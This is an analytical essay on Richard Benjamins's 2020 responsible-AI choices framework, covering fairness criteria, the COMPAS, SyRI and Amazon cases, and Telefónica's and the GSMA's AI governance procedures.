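# Richard Benjamins's "A Choices Framework for the Responsible Use of AI"

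## What does the article argue, and what was it answering?

In *A Choices Framework for the Responsible Use of AI* (2020), Richard Benjamins argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is neither ethical nor unethical by itself, and that the choices of the organisations that develop or apply it lead to more or less responsible use. He says organisations can make better decisions if they approach these choices methodically. The article is about responsible AI, which means developing, buying and using AI in a way that foresees and limits harm to people and society. It appeared online in 2020 and is on pages 49 to 53 of the first volume of the journal *AI and Ethics*, whose first issue came out in February 2021.

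Benjamins wrote the article while working for Telefónica, the Spanish telecommunications company. He was its Chief AI & Data Strategist and then, until March 2024, its Chief Responsible AI Officer, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Richard Benjamins*, which also lists him as a founding member of the journal's editorial board. He co-founded OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory for the social and ethical impact of AI. Fundación Pablo VI, a foundation represented on OdiseIA's board, describes it as an independent non-profit association of companies, universities and individuals. Benjamins now also stands to gain financially if organisations believe they need a method for using AI responsibly. DES's speaker page *Richard Benjamins* (2026) lists him as chief executive of both OdiseIA and RAIght.ai, a company that offers a platform for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks. RAIght.ai's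 needs include customers and funding, according to *RAIGHT AI* (2025), a listing by IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices.

The article's abstract gives the argument in three sentences, and its ten references show what Benjamins had in mind. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a structured literature review, briefly summarizes the choices themselves. According to that summary, he separates technical choices specific to AI from generic digital ones such as privacy, security and safety. The review's example of an AI-specific choice is continuous learning, in which a system keeps changing from new data after its owner has put it into use. Benjamins describes his method most fully in a companion paper for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (2020).

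### Many principles, little guidance

By 2020, companies, governments and campaign groups had spent about three years publishing AI principles, which are an organisation's public commitments on AI, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Jessica Fjeld, then at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to be hearing about "a new set of AI principles every other day". As she skimmed them, she recognised a recurring vocabulary but could not tell how similar the documents really were (Berkman Klein Center, 2020).

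In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld, Achten and colleagues compared thirty-six prominent AI principles documents. They identified forty-seven principles and grouped them into themes such as professional responsibility and the promotion of human values. They called these themes a "normative core", though they found notable differences in how the documents interpreted them.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched more widely and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The 84 include Telefónica's principles. No principle appeared in every document, but transparency came up in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

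Even when the documents used the same word, it often had different meanings. Depending on the document, "transparency" meant that developers should disclose source code, the limits of the system, or simply the fact that AI was in use. The principles could also conflict. Jobin and colleagues give the example that gathering ever larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias can make it hard to give individuals more control over their data. A company that had signed up to both fairness and privacy would have to resolve that conflict itself. The documents left it unclear which principles should come first, how to resolve conflicts, who should enforce the principles and how to comply with them.

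In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had also published ethics guidelines with seven requirements. Benjamins mentions these in the companion paper, along with AlgorithmWatch's directory of principles from more than 80 organisations. He complains that there was "little experience in what principles to choose" or in how to build them into an organisation's processes.

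The second half of that complaint is known as the principles-to-practice gap, the distance between an organisation's AI principles and what its staff and systems do. Similar gaps are much older than AI. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) reviews the literature on how organisations try to act responsibly with AI, and cites a 1990s study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the 1994 Fortune 1000 companies. The study found that firms had readily adopted ethics policies and codes, which cost little, but varied widely in how far they put them into practice.

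### The argument, step by step

Benjamins begins by saying that newspapers and popular media often lead people to believe that the technology is ethical or unethical in itself. He cites a 2018 Reuters story whose headline, "Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women", attributes the bias to the tool. He also cites ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and a report on a Dutch court that in 2020 stopped the government from using software to detect welfare fraud.

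Benjamins next claims that results depend on what the developers and users of AI decide. The cases in his reference list fit this reasonably well. People at Amazon decided to build a recruiting tool and later to scrap it, and the Dutch court ruled on a government's use of the software.

However, many of the harms that worry people are side effects that nobody decided on. The standard example is bias that a system learns from past data, and presumably no one at Amazon set out to mark women down. The claim still holds if "decision" includes choosing the training data, launching without a test for bias, or carrying on after a bad result. That seems a reasonable use of the word, but it means an organisation can "make a choice" without anyone in it noticing.

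The article then argues that if an organisation could have chosen otherwise, and the result depended on its choice, it should answer for the result. This view was less common in 2020 than it may sound. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely defined responsibility and named very different bearers of it: developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". They cite one document that favours holding AI itself accountable in a human-like manner, and six that reserve ultimate responsibility for humans, as Benjamins does. In its notes to a later podcast with him, Fundación Pablo VI expresses this view by saying that AI has no intention beyond the one people give it by programming it and acting through it.

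The argument does not make organisations solely responsible. In the companion paper, Benjamins leaves several matters, such as autonomous weapons and the future of work, to governments. The inference also holds only for an organisation that had a real alternative and could have known enough to take it.

Unlike the earlier claims, the final claim, that a method improves decisions, is an empirical one about how organisations behave. A reader could accept all the earlier claims and still doubt that a method would help.

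### Is the technology neutral?

The claim that AI is neither ethical nor unethical by itself sounds like the claim that technology is neutral, which many philosophers reject.

The case for neutrality is that one has to know how a technology is used before one can judge it. Ferretti, in *The Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with calculus, which helps one person launch a satellite that monitors the climate and another work out the path of a missile. Ruster gives a blunter version, in which the maker of a pipe cannot be responsible when somebody else turns it into a gun.

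Floridi (2023) argues against this view in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral*. He says that people always design a technology for some uses rather than others, according to values they may or may not state, so the design makes some outcomes easier than others before anyone uses it. He also suspects that those who chose the values defend neutrality because they usually prefer that nobody examine their choice. Ruster similarly puts "(perceived) neutrality" first among four barriers to responsible AI because it lets the people who build a system disown its consequences. If Benjamins were relying on neutrality, he would be giving organisations an excuse to avoid responsibility, which he wants to prevent.

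Benjamins doesn't need to rely on it. "Not ethical by itself" could mean that a system has no moral character until somebody uses it, which is the claim Floridi attacks. It could also mean that any moral character the system has came from people, which Floridi accepts, since he calls the design of any technology "a moral act". The abstract refers to organisations that *develop or apply* AI, so the choices Benjamins has in mind already include design decisions. On the second reading, Floridi's objection implies that some of the most important choices are made during design.

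A part of the objection that is harder to accommodate draws on Langdon Winner's 1980 argument, cited by Ruster, that artefacts can be political in two ways. Sometimes the design is flexible, and what matters is who decides it. Other technologies have fixed properties that go with a particular arrangement of power, whoever runs them. Where that is true, the only choice that matters is whether to build or adopt the technology at all, and advice on using it responsibly comes too late.

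### What practitioners say

The belief that tools are neutral also appears outside philosophy papers. Roberts and Zarrin (2026), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed eleven people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal with little human supervision. In each 30-minute interview, the participant worked through three invented business scenarios, divided into ten parts that grew steadily more awkward. The researchers then sorted the answers by the kind of reasoning behind them.

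Most participants rarely weighed values such as fairness and privacy against each other, although the researchers had expected them to. Some reasoned from the law, the business and the customer's freedom to decide; others from technical safeguards and human review; and others from moral duties that go beyond what the law requires. Most relied on one of these approaches throughout.

People in the customer-centred group often treated the tool as neutral and held the user responsible. One software engineer said "it's the people using the tool that decide how to use it", and asked whether a note-taking program would be at fault if he planned a robbery in it. A product manager thought customers were often closer to the decision.

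Eleven people are too few to show how common this view is, and the sorting relied on judgement, with no second coder to check it. The sorting is also slightly inconsistent, since the same engineering manager is quoted to illustrate safeguard-based reasoning in one place and counted as consistently customer-focused in another. The interviews do show that some people who make and sell these systems hold the view that Ruster calls a barrier, and can give reasons for it.

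One of the scenarios also shows what is wrong with those reasons. A company's sales agent has started using pushy but legal tactics, and complaints are rising. A colleague proposes a setting that lets each customer choose how aggressive the agent should be. The supplier would still have to decide whether to offer the setting, what range to allow and what the default should be, so the decision would not be the customer's alone. Many customers will presumably never change the default.

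"The organisation" also covers many people with unequal power. Ruster lists a lack of power to act as another barrier, drawing on a 2023 study in which Widder and colleagues found that software engineers could spot ethical problems without a checklist but struggled to do anything about them. Some could not afford to lose their job, some feared being blacklisted, and some needed their employer for a visa. This supports Benjamins's decision to address organisations rather than individual engineers, but it leaves open who inside the organisation makes the choices.

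### The organisation that buys a finished model

The reply to the neutrality objection was that design is one of the choices. When an organisation buys a finished model, someone else has already made that choice.

Benjamins holds buyers responsible too. In the companion paper he reports that Telefónica's staff must answer a questionnaire when they buy AI systems as well as when they build them, and that the company's principles also apply to its suppliers. A buyer decides whether to buy, from whom, for what purpose, and how much human checking to put around the result, and some harms depend mostly on those decisions. Ruster quotes an observation from earlier work on open-source software that a package can do exactly what its creators intended and still cause harm because somebody uses it for a purpose they did not intend.

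The reply is much weaker for the values built into the model, since the buyer may have no way to discover them. COMPAS, which appears in Benjamins's own reference list, is an example. A private company built the program, and the courts that used it could not see how it calculated its scores. Ruster describes a wider supply chain in which each party passes on a closed container. People along the chain acknowledge the harm but assume that dealing with it is someone else's job. The engineer with the robbery example holds the customer responsible, and the customer can do the same to the engineer. Ruster adds that tools for responsible AI often assume that a few people control the whole system, when in practice nobody does. A framework addressed to one organisation at a time is open to the same criticism.

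Contracts can close some of the gap. Ruster reports Widder and Nafus's proposal that customers use their contracts to demand the training data and model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and where it fails. A company the size of Telefónica can probably get such terms, but a small firm on a vendor's standard contract can only limit what it uses the product for or go without it.

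## Which choices does an organisation face, and how should it make them?

An organisation that wants to use AI responsibly has to decide which principles to adopt, what to use AI for, and how strict to be in each case. Benjamins sets out a procedure only for choosing principles, in the companion paper. His views on uses and strictness are less systematic and are spread across other papers he co-wrote at about the same time.

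### Choosing principles

The procedure has three steps, which shorten the long list of published principles to the ones that a given organisation needs.

The organisation first sets aside issues that governments should handle. Benjamins includes here the future of work, lethal autonomous weapons, liability, and the concentration of power and wealth. He thinks individual organisations, including public bodies and civil society groups, can act on privacy, security, fairness and transparency.

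Next, the organisation separates intended from unintended consequences. Using AI for good or bad ends is an explicit decision, so an organisation can control it. Bias is usually a side effect, and so is a lack of explainability, which means the organisation struggles to tell people why a system reached a result. Benjamins advises organisations to write their principles for the side effects they can do something about.

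Finally, the organisation decides how broad its principles should be. End-to-end principles cover everything an AI system needs, including general matters such as security and safety. AI-specific principles cover only problems particular to AI, such as explainability. Benjamins says the organisation's sector will influence these decisions. An airline or aircraft maker will care most about safety, while an insurer will put more weight on fairness and explainability.

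Telefónica mostly chose AI-specific principles. Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra (2019), in *Responsible AI by Design in Practice*, explain that the company has no AI principle for safety or robustness because, although both matter a great deal to a company that runs mobile antennas, that isn't because of AI. The European Commission's guidelines, which are meant for every sector, include both. Telefónica's approach avoids duplicating rules for issues its engineers already handle, but it depends on the older rules being good enough for AI systems.

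Job losses don't fit well into this procedure. Benjamins classes the future of work as an unintended consequence and assigns it to governments. Part of it does belong there. *Towards a framework for understanding societal and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Benjamins and Salazar García, 2020) raises questions that no single company can answer, such as how a country would pay for pensions if far fewer people worked, and whether it would need a tax on robots or a universal basic income. But a company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot to save on wages intends to cut those jobs. It also decides how quickly to cut them and whether to retrain anyone.

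In *From AI Principles to Responsible AI*, Benjamins describes autonomous weapons as a political matter for governments to decide. He then reports that Google employees protested against the company's part in a defence project and that Google said it would stay out of such projects in future, so a company decided a matter he had assigned to governments.

Benjamins can accommodate these cases because he treats the division between companies and governments as a continuum. Still, an organisation that follows his steps should check whether any part of a "government" matter depends on its own decisions before excluding it. Otherwise, it can use the procedure as an excuse to ignore some of the largest effects of its use of AI.

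### When a side effect is no longer a surprise

The distinction between intended and unintended consequences also changes over time. Benjamins concedes that as organisations get better at noticing and reducing side effects, those that persist may come to count as intended. Amazon's recruiting tool, one of the article's three cases, shows why this matters.

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reports that an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building the tool in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on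 male engineers' CVs.

Amazon knew about the problem by 2015. It edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Bias was only one reason, since the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

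The main choices in this case were which training data to use and, later, whether to continue. Anyone who had counted the men and women among past applicants could have predicted the bias from the start. After 2015, Amazon chose to let recruiters consult rankings from a tool with a known fault.

Benjamins doesn't say how often a side effect has to recur, or who has to know about it, before it counts as intended. One workable rule would be to treat a side effect as the organisation's decision once someone with the power to stop it finds out. Alone, this rule would give companies a reason not to look for side effects, so launching without a test for bias has to count as a decision too.

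### Technical choices

The article divides technical choices into AI-specific and generic digital ones, a division that *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* summarises. The companion paper makes a similar distinction between AI-specific and end-to-end principles.

The review's AI-specific example is continuous learning, a choice that rarely arose with older software. A bank could freeze its credit model after testing it, or let the model keep adjusting to new customers. A frozen model may become outdated, while one that keeps adjusting may change until the bank's test results no longer describe it. Benjamins later told MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI / Panelist* series that companies making extensive use of AI should continuously monitor its social and ethical impacts. This is particularly important for a model that keeps changing.

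This choice also affects who is liable for harm. Benjamins and Salazar García explain that a manufacturer is traditionally liable for a faulty device and a user for misusing it. When a system keeps learning, it may behave in ways the manufacturer did not foresee, making it unclear who should be liable. Benjamins leaves liability law to governments, but the organisation's decision to let the system keep learning contributes to this uncertainty.

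Security is less generic than the division suggests. Benjamins and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered a stop sign too slightly for a human to notice, and the vision systems of autonomous vehicles read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Nobody had to break into a computer to do this, so ordinary security checks could easily miss it. An organisation that relies on its existing security procedures should check whether they cover this kind of attack.

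The article's reference list also includes a survey of explainable AI that Benjamins co-wrote, and Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the use of sensitive personal data such as race, religion and health.

His 2019 paper describes a trade-off between precision and explainability. People can understand a small decision tree or a linear regression by reading the model itself. A large neural network may predict more precisely, but it is much harder to explain. Developers can run a separate program such as LIME to work out which inputs mattered most for a particular result. An organisation can therefore choose a model that people can read directly, or a more complicated one with an explanation added afterwards.

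Sensitive data creates a conflict between privacy and fairness. Deleting race from a dataset may not stop a model from discriminating by race, because other variables can be closely correlated with it. Checking for such discrimination usually requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Telefónica's tool for correcting bias, Luca Ethics, also needs this information because it sets a separate threshold for each sensitive group. A company that refuses to collect such data protects its customers' privacy but loses the most direct way to check whether it treats them fairly.

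### Choosing what to use AI for

The companion paper recommends that organisations focus their principles on side effects. Taken literally, this would mean the principles did not cover the decision about what to use AI for. Telefónica didn't go that far, as its principle of human-centric AI rules out any negative impact on human rights, intended or not, from AI in its products and services.

Benjamins and Salazar García list cyberattacks, terrorism and fake news as intentional bad uses. Few organisations will need a method to reject those, and the law already forbids many of them. Organisations will find it much harder to judge uses that have a respectable purpose but seriously harm the people affected, such as the Dutch welfare-fraud system that the article cites.

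The system was called SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie. According to *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020), the government had been cross-referencing citizens' personal data from various databases since 2014 to find unlikely profiles that deserved investigation. The government introduced SyRI despite major objections from the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State. *Annotatie SyRI* (2020), a Dutch case note, lists five projects that began in 2015 or later, including two in Rotterdam and one in Haarlem.

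The projects probably didn't achieve much. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that Rotterdam's mayor stopped one in the summer of 2019 because it "went too far". It also cites a report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any fraud in the other four areas.

Civil society groups, a trade union and two individuals took the state to court. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy, and the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

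IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* explains the reasons. The state had not published the risk model or its indicators, and the law did not require it to tell people it had processed their data. The law was also vague about how much data the state could collect and why. The judges saw a risk of bias against people in poorer neighbourhoods, but nobody could check because of the secrecy. The government did not appeal.

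The judges ruled against using this system on these people with so few safeguards. They did not rule out fraud detection as such, and the IAPP article suggests that a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it. SyRI therefore supports Benjamins's main claim fairly well. Rotterdam's mayor and the national government made different decisions about the same technology, and the government could have published more and collected less.

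The SyRI case fits less well with Benjamins's division between governments and organisations. The Dutch state wrote the law on SyRI and also used the system, so it set the limits on its own conduct. The ruling also didn't settle the wider question of whether to use such systems. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes other neighbourhood projects against welfare fraud, for which the benefits authorities used a risk model to flag suspicious addresses. The same model had played a part in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters.

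### How strict to be

Benjamins and Salazar García write that private companies should be clear about "how responsible they want to act and become". They doubt one approach will suit every use, since a decision about marketing will probably do less damage than one about insurance premiums or a medical diagnosis. For safety-critical systems, they suggest developers may need to prove mathematically that the system works correctly in all possible circumstances. A film recommendation hardly needs an explanation, but they consider it unacceptable for a "robo-judge" to settle a dispute between a patient and a health insurer without giving reasons.

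The phrase "want to act" makes strictness sound like a matter of company preference. The paper's examples suggest a better standard: how badly a mistake could hurt somebody. Those who would suffer from a wrong diagnosis mostly don't decide how carefully to test the software.

An organisation also has to decide which mistakes to tolerate. A system that predicts reoffending can flag someone who would not reoffend (a false positive) or miss someone who will (a false negative). Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Benjamins and Salazar García argue that in health, justice and transport, defining "accuracy" is therefore not a technical decision, and may even be a political one.

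It gets harder when the system's mistakes affect groups differently. Benjamins and colleagues describe three criteria of fairness between groups:

- **Independence** means that the system flags the same share of each group.
- **Separation** means that the error rates are equal. The system catches the same share of actual reoffenders in each group, and wrongly flags the same share of everybody else.
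- **Sufficiency** means that a flag is equally reliable for each group, so that the same share of flagged people turn out to reoffend.

They note that no system can meet all three at once. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend. A test catches 80% of the reoffenders in both groups and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

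| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The two groups have equal error rates, so the test meets the criterion of separation. But it flags 50 people in group A, 80% of them correctly, and 32 in group B, only half of them correctly.

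Changing the test replaces one kind of unfairness with another. If it flagged 50 people in each group, at least 30 of the flags in group B would be wrong, because that group has only 20 reoffenders. If it flagged only the 10 riskiest people in group B and 8 of them reoffended, 80% of its flags there would be correct, but it would catch only 40% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 80% of group A's.

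The problem is general. Let *p* be the share of a group that will reoffend, *t* the share of reoffenders that the test flags, and *w* the share of other people that it wrongly flags. The test flags *pt* + (1 − *p*)*w* of the group, and *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*w*) of the people it flags will reoffend. Suppose *t* and *w* are the same for two groups but *p* is different. The test then flags equal shares of both groups only if *t* equals *w*, which makes it no better than guessing. A useful test is equally reliable for both groups only if *w* is zero. Real tests wrongly flag some people, so somebody has to choose a criterion.

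Telefónica made such a choice with Luca Ethics, which adjusts a model to satisfy "equal opportunity". This is a weaker form of separation under which the model correctly identifies the same share of actual positives in each group, but the false positive rate can still differ. That may be reasonable for loans, where the actual positives are people who would repay, but it would be a strange choice for predicting crime, where the people wrongly flagged have the most to complain about. The 2019 paper also calls for a single measure of fairness. This would make systems easier to compare, but its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and the organisations using it might not notice that this decision had been made.

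### COMPAS

The reoffending scores that the article cites show the same conflict with real people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, had scored from 1 to 10 in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a flag and checked whether the police arrested the person for a new offence within two years.

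Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk. Yet its flags were about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the flagged black defendants and 59% of the flagged white ones reoffended.

So COMPAS came close to meeting sufficiency but fell far short of separation. ProPublica's counts also show that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in this sample reoffended. With that gap, an imperfect test could not have met both criteria. ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the program treated black defendants worse. Other researchers dispute its statistics and reject the charge of racial bias. Much of this disagreement is about which criterion matters, which better data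 would not resolve. Equal reliability on average is presumably little comfort to someone who stays in jail before trial because of a wrong prediction.

The reoffending figures also depend on the choice of measure. ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the figures will exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a test can look equally reliable for both partly because it repeats the bias of the police.

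Not all of COMPAS's faults were mathematically unavoidable, though. Only 20% of the people it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so, and a more accurate test could reduce the number of mistakes in both groups. Broward County also chose not to use a separate test that Northpointe offered for women. Within two years, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk had reoffended, but only 48% of the women, so the same rating overstated the danger from women.

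## How does a choice become a working procedure?

Benjamins cites Responsible AI by Design as an example of an organisation acting on its choices. It is Telefónica's method for building its AI principles into the systems it makes and buys, and Benjamins and colleagues describe it in a 2019 paper. Telefónica then had about 127,000 employees in 24 countries, so one ethics expert could not have reviewed every project.

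The method has five parts: the principles, training, a questionnaire, technical tools, and a governance model that settles who is responsible for what.

### The five parts

Telefónica published its principles in October 2018, six months before the European Commission's guidelines. The principles commit the company to AI that is fair, transparent and explainable, human-centric, and private and secure by design, and to checking the logic and data of its suppliers' systems. They leave out safety because Telefónica did not see it as a problem specific to AI, and accountability, one of the Commission's seven requirements, because the company dealt with it in the governance model.

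Privacy and security aren't specific to AI either, but Telefónica put them on its list because AI systems depend so heavily on data. According to the company's own description of the method, the questionnaire refers managers to the data protection officer and the chief information security officer, whose departments already handled these matters, rather than to new procedures.

Employees can take a half-hour training course or a fuller one of about an hour, in Spanish, English or Portuguese. The 2019 plan was to start with the people who design, develop or buy AI systems, and later train call-centre and social media staff, who might have to answer customers' questions about AI.

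Benjamins and colleagues write that most people see bias as a natural feature of the data that nobody should alter, and the training has to overcome this belief. Their example is that fewer women than men study engineering. They argue that society and stereotypes also shape such decisions, which a developer may put down to free choice. An employee who still sees bias as natural after the training could answer every question about fairness honestly and find nothing wrong.

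Managers need the technical tools because they can't answer some of the questions just by thinking about them. Telefónica has its own tools for anonymising data, detecting discrimination against protected groups, and showing customers what personal data it holds. Its bias tool, Luca Ethics, adjusts a model after developers have finished it, so it works on any existing classification model. But according to the 2019 paper, correcting the data or the training process gives better performance.

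Explainability was harder to support. Most tools produced one fixed type of explanation, although a data scientist, a regulator and a customer need different ones. Researchers also hadn't agreed on what an explanation should be.

### One product, from the form to the directors

Suppose a product manager at Telefónica wants a model that predicts which customers will leave, so the company can offer them a discount. The product and figures below are invented, but the steps are Telefónica's.

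During the design phase, the manager fills in an online form with 12 questions covering all the principles. She has to consider what personal data the model uses and why, and whether the model could put anyone's human rights at risk. If a supplier built the model, she also has to consider how it works and what data went into it.

Fairness is the difficult part here. Suppose 200 of the company's 1,000 younger customers are about to leave, but only 50 of its 1,000 older ones. The model identifies 80% of the leavers in each group, 160 younger customers and 40 older ones, so it satisfies equal opportunity, the criterion Luca Ethics uses. But even if the model never flags anybody by mistake, 16% of the younger customers get a discount and only 4% of the older ones. Older customers will pay more on average because they are loyal, and the manager can't learn from the tool whether that is acceptable.

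If she thinks it is, she receives an email with her answers, any recommendations and a list of issues to revisit. Nobody else has to get involved. If she has doubts about possible harm, she can ask the Responsible AI Champion, the company's contact for questions about AI and ethics. The Champion might suggest a separate discount for long-standing customers, which could resolve her doubts.

If the Champion can't resolve her doubt, it automatically goes to the second level, a fixed group of experts from several fields, who look for a solution with her. This group can deal with conflicts whose parts the form assigns to different departments, such as whether to collect data on customers' ethnic origin to check the model for bias.

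The third level is the Responsible Business Office, which brings together the global directors of the relevant departments. A case goes there if it might damage the company's reputation. A case in which pensioners pay more than younger customers would presumably qualify, because a newspaper could report it.

Reputation is a questionable trigger. It often works, since people who suffer harm tend to complain, but they can only complain about what they know. A customer who never gets a discount probably won't find out that a model was involved. Review of a serious harm that is likely to stay hidden could therefore stop at the second level. Telefónica also doesn't specify who can block a launch if the experts and the manager disagree.

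### When the manager has no doubts

The bigger weakness is at the first level. The manager assesses her own product, which she presumably wants to launch, and nobody else has to look at it unless she has a doubt. Even an honest manager can get this wrong, because the method is mainly meant to catch unintended side effects, which she is most likely to miss. The questions are supposed to help her notice them, but someone with a deadline can usually interpret a question so that the answer is "no problem".

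As part of its procedure, Telefónica logs every completed form "for inspection, statistics and actions if so required". A manager who writes that her model treats all groups fairly leaves a record that others can check. This will discourage careless answers only if someone checks, and Telefónica doesn't say how often that happens. Inspecting a random sample of the forms that raised no doubts would be an easy way to find out what managers overlook.

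The company also chose self-assessment. Benjamins and colleagues argue that "as a start, self-control is more effective than control through specific committees". They thought committees slow down innovation, and expected their own method to cause only a slight delay, make mistakes less likely and help the public accept the products. They also wanted to raise awareness among staff before imposing many controls. Starting this way makes sense in a company where few people have thought about the subject, because a committee can't review a problem that nobody recognises. The argument for keeping self-assessment is weaker once staff have been trained.

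Benjamins returned to the subject after leaving his post at Telefónica. Wharton's *Dr. Richard Benjamins discusses Telefónica’s journey towards responsible AI* summarises a conversation in which he and Professor Kevin Werbach distinguish permission-based ethics committees, which must approve a project before it can go ahead, from problem-based ones, which step in when somebody brings them a difficulty, as Telefónica's expert group did.

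If every project requires permission, review no longer depends on a manager having doubts, but the committee must also spend time on harmless projects. It also needs people who understand AI ethics, who are scarce according to the conversation. The right arrangement depends partly on how much AI a company uses. A firm with five AI systems could have a committee review all of them, but for a firm with hundreds, it seems better to require permission only above a certain level of risk.

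### From a questionnaire to a register

Telefónica has since reduced its reliance on the product manager. In 2022 it began a pilot with an ethics expert group, several Champions and an AI Office. On 1 December 2023 it approved an internal regulation that binds the group's companies and employees and is managed by its compliance departments. The slides in Telefónica's *Beyond automation responsible AI in business unveiled* (2024) list an "AI ethics committee" among the new roles. But the regulation involves ethics experts only "where needed", which still sounds closer to a problem-based committee than a permission-based one.

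The company now keeps a register of its uses of AI and analyses the risks of each. Alburquerque Magán, a member of the AI Ethics team, explains in *What is responsible AI* that the team manages this analysis and gives business units measures for reducing the risks it finds. According to Telefónica's account of the current model, the process includes checking that a system meets the requirements before the company deploys or sells it.

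According to Telefónica's *Consolidated Annual Report 2025* (2026), a specialist team called AI Coordination monitors the "AI Business Owners" in charge of individual systems. Champions, once described as a single point of contact, now work within the product and service areas, where they advise colleagues and monitor uses of AI.

In the discount example, the manager would now have to register the model, and its risks would be analyzed even if she had no doubts about it. This improves on the original procedure, although the company still has to make sure that staff register everything. The Champions know the products well, but they may find it awkward to obstruct colleagues they work with every day.

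Telefónica has also partly reversed its original choice of issues. Its risk assessments now cover health and safety, and when it revised its principles in 2024, it added one on the environment. This is probably partly because the company wants the new model to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act as well as its own principles. Telefónica still handles privacy separately, and its *Privacy Governance* sets out four levels, from a data delegate in each area up to an executive committee or internal governance board.

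### The mobile industry's roadmap

Other operators now share a similar approach. In September 2024 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, published a Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap, which companies can use to assess how developed their procedures are. Telefónica, whose chief executive at the time also chaired the GSMA's board, was one of five operators that championed it. According to the GSMA, nineteen operators had committed to using the roadmap by its launch.

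An assessor rates a company on 20 items in five areas: vision, operating model, technical controls, third parties, and change management and communications (GSMA, 2024). Each item gets one of four levels, from "foundational" to "advanced". According to GSMA's *Navigating the Path of Responsible AI*, the lowest level requires at least AI principles, defined roles, a basic register of AI uses and some criteria for choosing suppliers.

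The level a company should aim for depends on what it wants to do with AI. A company that uses off-the-shelf products internally can aim for a lower level than one whose systems make autonomous decisions about customers. Benjamins and Salazar García had asked companies to be clear about how responsible they wanted to be. The roadmap gives them less freedom, because a company that plans riskier uses should have stronger controls.

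The shared guidance also differs from Telefónica's original method in two ways. GSMA's *Best Practice Tools* (2024) includes safety and robustness, as well as environmental impact, among its recommended principles. It also recommends screening every proposed use for risk at the start and having representatives from across the company examine high-risk uses in depth. A high risk rating triggers this review whether or not the manager is worried. However, the person in charge of the proposed use still fills in the initial screening, so an optimistic manager can affect whether the review happens.

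The scoring also has a flaw, because the overall result is the average of the 20 ratings and can hide weakness in one area. If the four levels count as 1 to 4, a company that is "advanced" on 16 items but only "foundational" on all four technical controls gets (16 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 3.4. This is above "performing", the second-highest level, even though the company's checks on data and models are rudimentary and its monitoring has barely begun. The separate score for technical controls would show the problem, but a company could choose to publicise only the average.

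Companies can assess themselves or have a third party do it. The GSMA suggests supporting the ratings with evidence such as published principles, job descriptions, registers, monitoring logs and audit reports. Much of this evidence would show that a company has a procedure, but not whether the procedure has prevented any harm.

### Missing results

Telefónica's published accounts of the method also don't report how many forms managers have completed, how many projects changed as a result, or whether the company has ever stopped one. The 2019 paper lists products that reflect the principles, including a program that recommends mobile phones and explains its suggestions, and a "transparency center" where users of the virtual assistant Aura can see and control their personal data. These examples show that Telefónica's teams can build such features, but not that the questionnaire or the escalation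 process led to them.

In its 2025 annual report, Telefónica states that "no quantitative indicators have been defined" for Responsibility by Design, the wider programme that includes the AI assessments, although it monitors and assesses its products and services. The company does report 13 confirmed fines for privacy violations in 2025, totalling €364,513. It also reports a score for how willing customers are to recommend it, and that score affects some employees' pay. Without an indicator for responsible AI, the company can't reward managers for it in the same way.

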